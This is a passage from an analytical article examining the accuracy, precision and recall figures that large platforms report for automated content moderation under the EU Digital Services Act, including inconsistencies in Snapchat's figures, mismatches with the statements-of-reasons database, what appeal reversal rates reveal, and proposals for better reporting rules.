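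The implied share of rule-breaking posts is three-quarters for X and 96% for TikTok, which is implausibly high for everything posted on those platforms. Their figures look more like results from posts that people or software had already singled out, while those for Facebook and for YouTube's user content could come from something close to ordinary posts. If a platform averaged its figures over several classifiers, the implied share may not describe any real set of posts. Either way, readers cannot conclude from this table that X's classifiers are better than Facebook's.

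#### YouTube and Facebook

YouTube's figures imply that about 10,800 of every million items broke the rules. Its automation caught 16 of these and wrongly flagged about three other items. That made it 98.9% accurate, the same as a classifier that flagged nothing.

YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% is so low that it probably doesn't cover the same things as the company's count of moderation actions. YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user content under its terms and conditions. If automation took half of these and 86% of its decisions were right, it correctly flagged about 13 million items. With a recall of 0.15%, there would have been almost 9 billion violating items in six months. A reader can't tell which part of YouTube's moderation the recall figure describes.

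Facebook's 52% is easier to believe because it implies a low prevalence of violations. Meta separately estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity made up about 0.1% of content views on Facebook at the end of 2025, which also suggests that violations are rare, though the estimate covers only one policy and counts views instead of posts.

Meta's precision figures are harder to reconcile. It reported 96% for automation on Facebook in the EU, but its worldwide figure for the third quarter of 2025, which also covers people's decisions, was "more than 90%". If the worldwide figure were exactly 90%, and automation made 81% of removals and was right 96% of the time, the other removals would have been right only about 64% of the time. People may make that many mistakes on difficult posts, but the two figures may also differ because they cover different countries or use different sampling or definitions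 of a mistake.

#### TikTok and the meaning of recall

Social Media Today reports that, according to TikTok, automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and 97.6% of those automated decisions were confirmed as correct. These percentages match the recall and precision in TikTok's report.

But "all violating content" can't include violations that TikTok never found, unless TikTok estimated their number from a sample. If it counted only the content it found, the 93.8% measures how much of the work its software does and gives little information about how much harmful content stays up.

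A classifier's reported recall can depend heavily on which harmful posts the company counts. Suppose a platform has 100 harmful posts. Its classifier removes 50, people remove five more after complaints, and nobody finds the other 45. The classifier caught 50% of all the harmful posts but 91% of those the platform removed. A company that looks hard for the posts its classifier missed would report a recall of 50%, while a less careful company could report 91% and appear to have a much better classifier.

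In its instructions, the Commission asks for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". If platforms calculated the figures only on that content, recall and accuracy would be useless. The classifier flagged every item in the set and so missed none, which means recall would always be 100% and accuracy would equal precision. None of the platforms reported figures like that, so each must have chosen a wider set of items. The template doesn't specify which wider set to use.

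#### Snapchat's impossible figures

Snapchat's reported recall (95%), precision (94%) and accuracy (84%) can't all describe the same set of items. With 95% recall, the system misses 5 of every 100 violating items. With 94% precision, the 95 it correctly flags come with about 6 false alarms. That makes about 11 errors among at least 106 items, so accuracy must be at least about 89.6%. Rounding is far too small to explain the gap between that and the reported 84%.

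Averaging is an obvious suspect, but a simple average can't explain it either. In any two-by-two table, the misses are a smaller share of all items than of the positives, and the false alarms are a smaller share of all items than of the flags. It follows that:

$$1-a \;\le\; (1-r) + (1-P)$$

When measured on the same sample, a classifier's overall error rate cannot exceed the sum of its miss rate and its share of wrong flags. The same is true of averages across classifiers if all three measures give each classifier the same weight. Snapchat's miss rate and share of wrong flags add up to 11%, but its overall error rate was 16%. Snapchat must therefore have calculated the measures on different samples, weighted them differently, defined one of them in an unusual way or made a mistake. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026), released on 1 April, is a second version of the February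 report, so anyone using Snapchat's figures should check which version they come from.

Trujillo and colleagues scored each platform's report from 1 to 5 for formatting, consistency and completeness. They gave Snapchat a 5 for consistency, but they were mainly checking whether the numbers of actions and the categories agreed, and its report may deserve a good mark for that. They also propose validating reports automatically before publication, and the inequality above would be an easy rule to add.

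### Results by language

A breakdown by language could show whether a platform's classifiers work as well in Latvian as in English. According to Trujillo and colleagues, four platforms gave such a breakdown in their first reports. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn 22 and X only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave results by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Trujillo and colleagues later contradict their account of LinkedIn, saying it reported by country.

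Snapchat explained that it used countries as a substitute for languages because it doesn't generally track the language of its content, or can't because of the type of content. That is reasonable for Hungary but not for Belgium, which has three official languages. A classifier that works well in Dutch and badly in German would get a single Belgian score, which would hardly change if the German results got worse, because most Belgians speak Dutch or French.

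Trujillo and colleagues think Pinterest probably omitted the language figures because the platform consists mostly of pictures. The template does exclude an item from these figures if neither its sound nor its text breaks the rules, but that wouldn't cover a picture with an illegal caption. Under the Commission's instructions, a report that omits part of the template is incomplete unless the company gives a specific and objective reason.

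Even a full set of 24 scores is hard to interpret without sample sizes, which the template's numerical form has no field for. If a classifier is tested on 300 violating posts in a language and its recall is 52%, the margin of error is almost ±6 percentage points. With 30 posts, it is about ±18 points. A platform might have tested its Maltese classifier on so few posts that an apparent difference from English is due only to chance.

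Breaking error rates down by policy also matters, as well as by language. Spam made up 46% of Facebook's removals of ordinary content in the first half of 2025, and 56% of the automated ones. The overall precision of automated removals could therefore be high mainly because the software recognises spam well, even if it often misclassifies jokes as threats. The template calls for results by system and allows a split between images, audio, video and text, but it doesn't require error rates for each policy.

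### How many decisions were wrong

To work out how many people an error rate affects, a reader needs to know how many decisions it applies to. The DSA provides two sources for this number, the reports and a public database. Platforms must send the database a record of each moderation decision, called a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) points out that the database and the reports now use the same categories, so that people can check one against the other.

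Trujillo and colleagues did this with 630 million records from the eight platforms. They compared the actions that platforms took on their own initiative because of their terms and conditions:

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
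| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |

The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all its records as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible given that X acted on practically all of the content the day it appeared.

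These differences affect estimates of the harm. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025. If automation removed 93.8% of them and 2.4% of its decisions were wrong, it wrongly removed about 2.5 million. Applying the same percentages to the 258.7 million actions in TikTok's report gives 5.8 million wrong decisions. The two totals don't necessarily conflict, because some of the additional actions may be milder than removal, but the harm to users would be different.

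Trends are just as easy to misread. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025, a quarter of the later number. But the earlier figure covers only violations of TikTok's Community Guidelines, while the later one also includes advertisements, shop listings and, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, comments for the first time. Comments may be harder or easier to classify than videos, so adding them could change the error rates even if the software stayed the same.

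### What appeals add

Under the DSA, users can appeal a moderation decision to the platform or take the dispute to an independent settlement body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

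A reversal rate of 30% on appeal could be consistent with the precision of 94% or more that seven of the eight platforms reported for automated moderation of user content. The appeals cover more platforms, a longer period and decisions made by people as well as automated ones. Even for the same decisions, the two figures could differ this much because users choose whether to appeal.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 40,000 of them (4%) wrongly. If users appeal 10% of the wrongful removals and 1% of the correct ones, the platform receives 4,000 justified appeals and 9,600 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it will reverse 29% of the removals that users appealed, even though 96% of all its removals were correct.

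The same reversal rate is compatible with much worse moderation. If *k* is how many times likelier people are to appeal a wrong removal than a right one, and the platform decides every appeal correctly, then:

$$\frac{\text{reversed}}{\text{upheld}} = k \times \frac{1-P}{P}$$

With 30% of appeals reversed, a precision of 96% implies that users appeal wrongful removals at about 10 times the rate of correct ones (*k* ≈ 10), while a precision of 80% implies a *k* of only about 1.7. To tell which precision is right, someone would have to check a random sample of removals and measure how often users appeal the wrongful and the correct ones.

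The cases that reach a settlement body are even more selected. Most people accept the first decision or give up after losing an appeal, so those who continue probably have unusually strong cases or care unusually much about the outcome. The 52% shows that outside reviewers often found the platforms' decisions in these disputes wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the millions of other decisions were wrong.

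Platforms reversed almost 50 million of their own decisions on appeal in two years, which gives a rough minimum for the number of errors. Not every reversal corrects a classifier's mistake, since a person may have made the original decision or the user may have supplied new context. Still, so many reversals make a precision of 96% seem less reassuring.

Appeals provide less information about misses, because a person whose harmful post stays up has no reason to complain. Somebody who reported the post can challenge the decision to leave it up, and the template has a separate count for those complaints, but they cover only posts that somebody noticed and reported.

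### Which rules make the numbers usable

Under Articles 13 and 15 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will have to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Buyers can then compare this information with their own situation. But the Act leaves the choice of metrics largely to the provider, so some buyers might get only a single accuracy figure.

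The EU's temporary rules of 2021 on scanning private messages for child abuse material (Regulation 2021/1232) were more specific about the type of error. They required companies that scanned messages to publish the numbers and ratios of false positives for each technology. They didn't specify the denominator, so a company could divide its false positives by its flags or by all the messages it scanned, and the second figure would be far smaller. The rules also didn't require a miss rate.

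The DSA template is better than either, because it requires both precision and recall. Its main weakness is that it requires ratios without specifying which set of items they should be calculated from. Requiring the four counts in the two-by-two table would solve much of this. Readers could calculate every measure themselves, see how common violations were in the test and work out the margins of error. Snapchat could not have entered its combination of figures. Platforms that oversample rare violations would also have to publish the weights they used.

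The rule should also say how to choose the items. A random sample of new posts, taken before any classifier acts on them and labelled by people who can't see its output, would include the violations that nobody reported. Large platforms could manage the labelling. If 1% of posts break the rules, finding about 300 violations in each of 24 languages means labelling 720,000 posts, which takes 12,000 hours at a minute per post. That is about two hours for each of the 6,024 moderators YouTube reported whose work doesn't depend on language, although people who read each language would have to do the labelling. If only 0.1% of posts break the rules, it would be about 20 hours each, but sampling suspicious-looking posts more heavily would reduce the work.

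One drawback of a random sample of posts is that a post seen by ten people counts as much as one seen by ten million. The Commission already asks platforms for the share of views that go to violating content. Publishing recall by views as well as by posts would show whether a classifier mostly misses obscure posts or popular ones.

Finally, somebody outside the company needs to check the labels. Automatic validation would catch impossible figures like Snapchat's, but it wouldn't catch a platform that reported 94% recall because it never looked for the posts it missed. The DSA already requires very large platforms to have an independent audit at least once a year and to publish the auditor's report. The auditor could draw a few hundred random posts from the company's test sample, have other people label them and compare the results.
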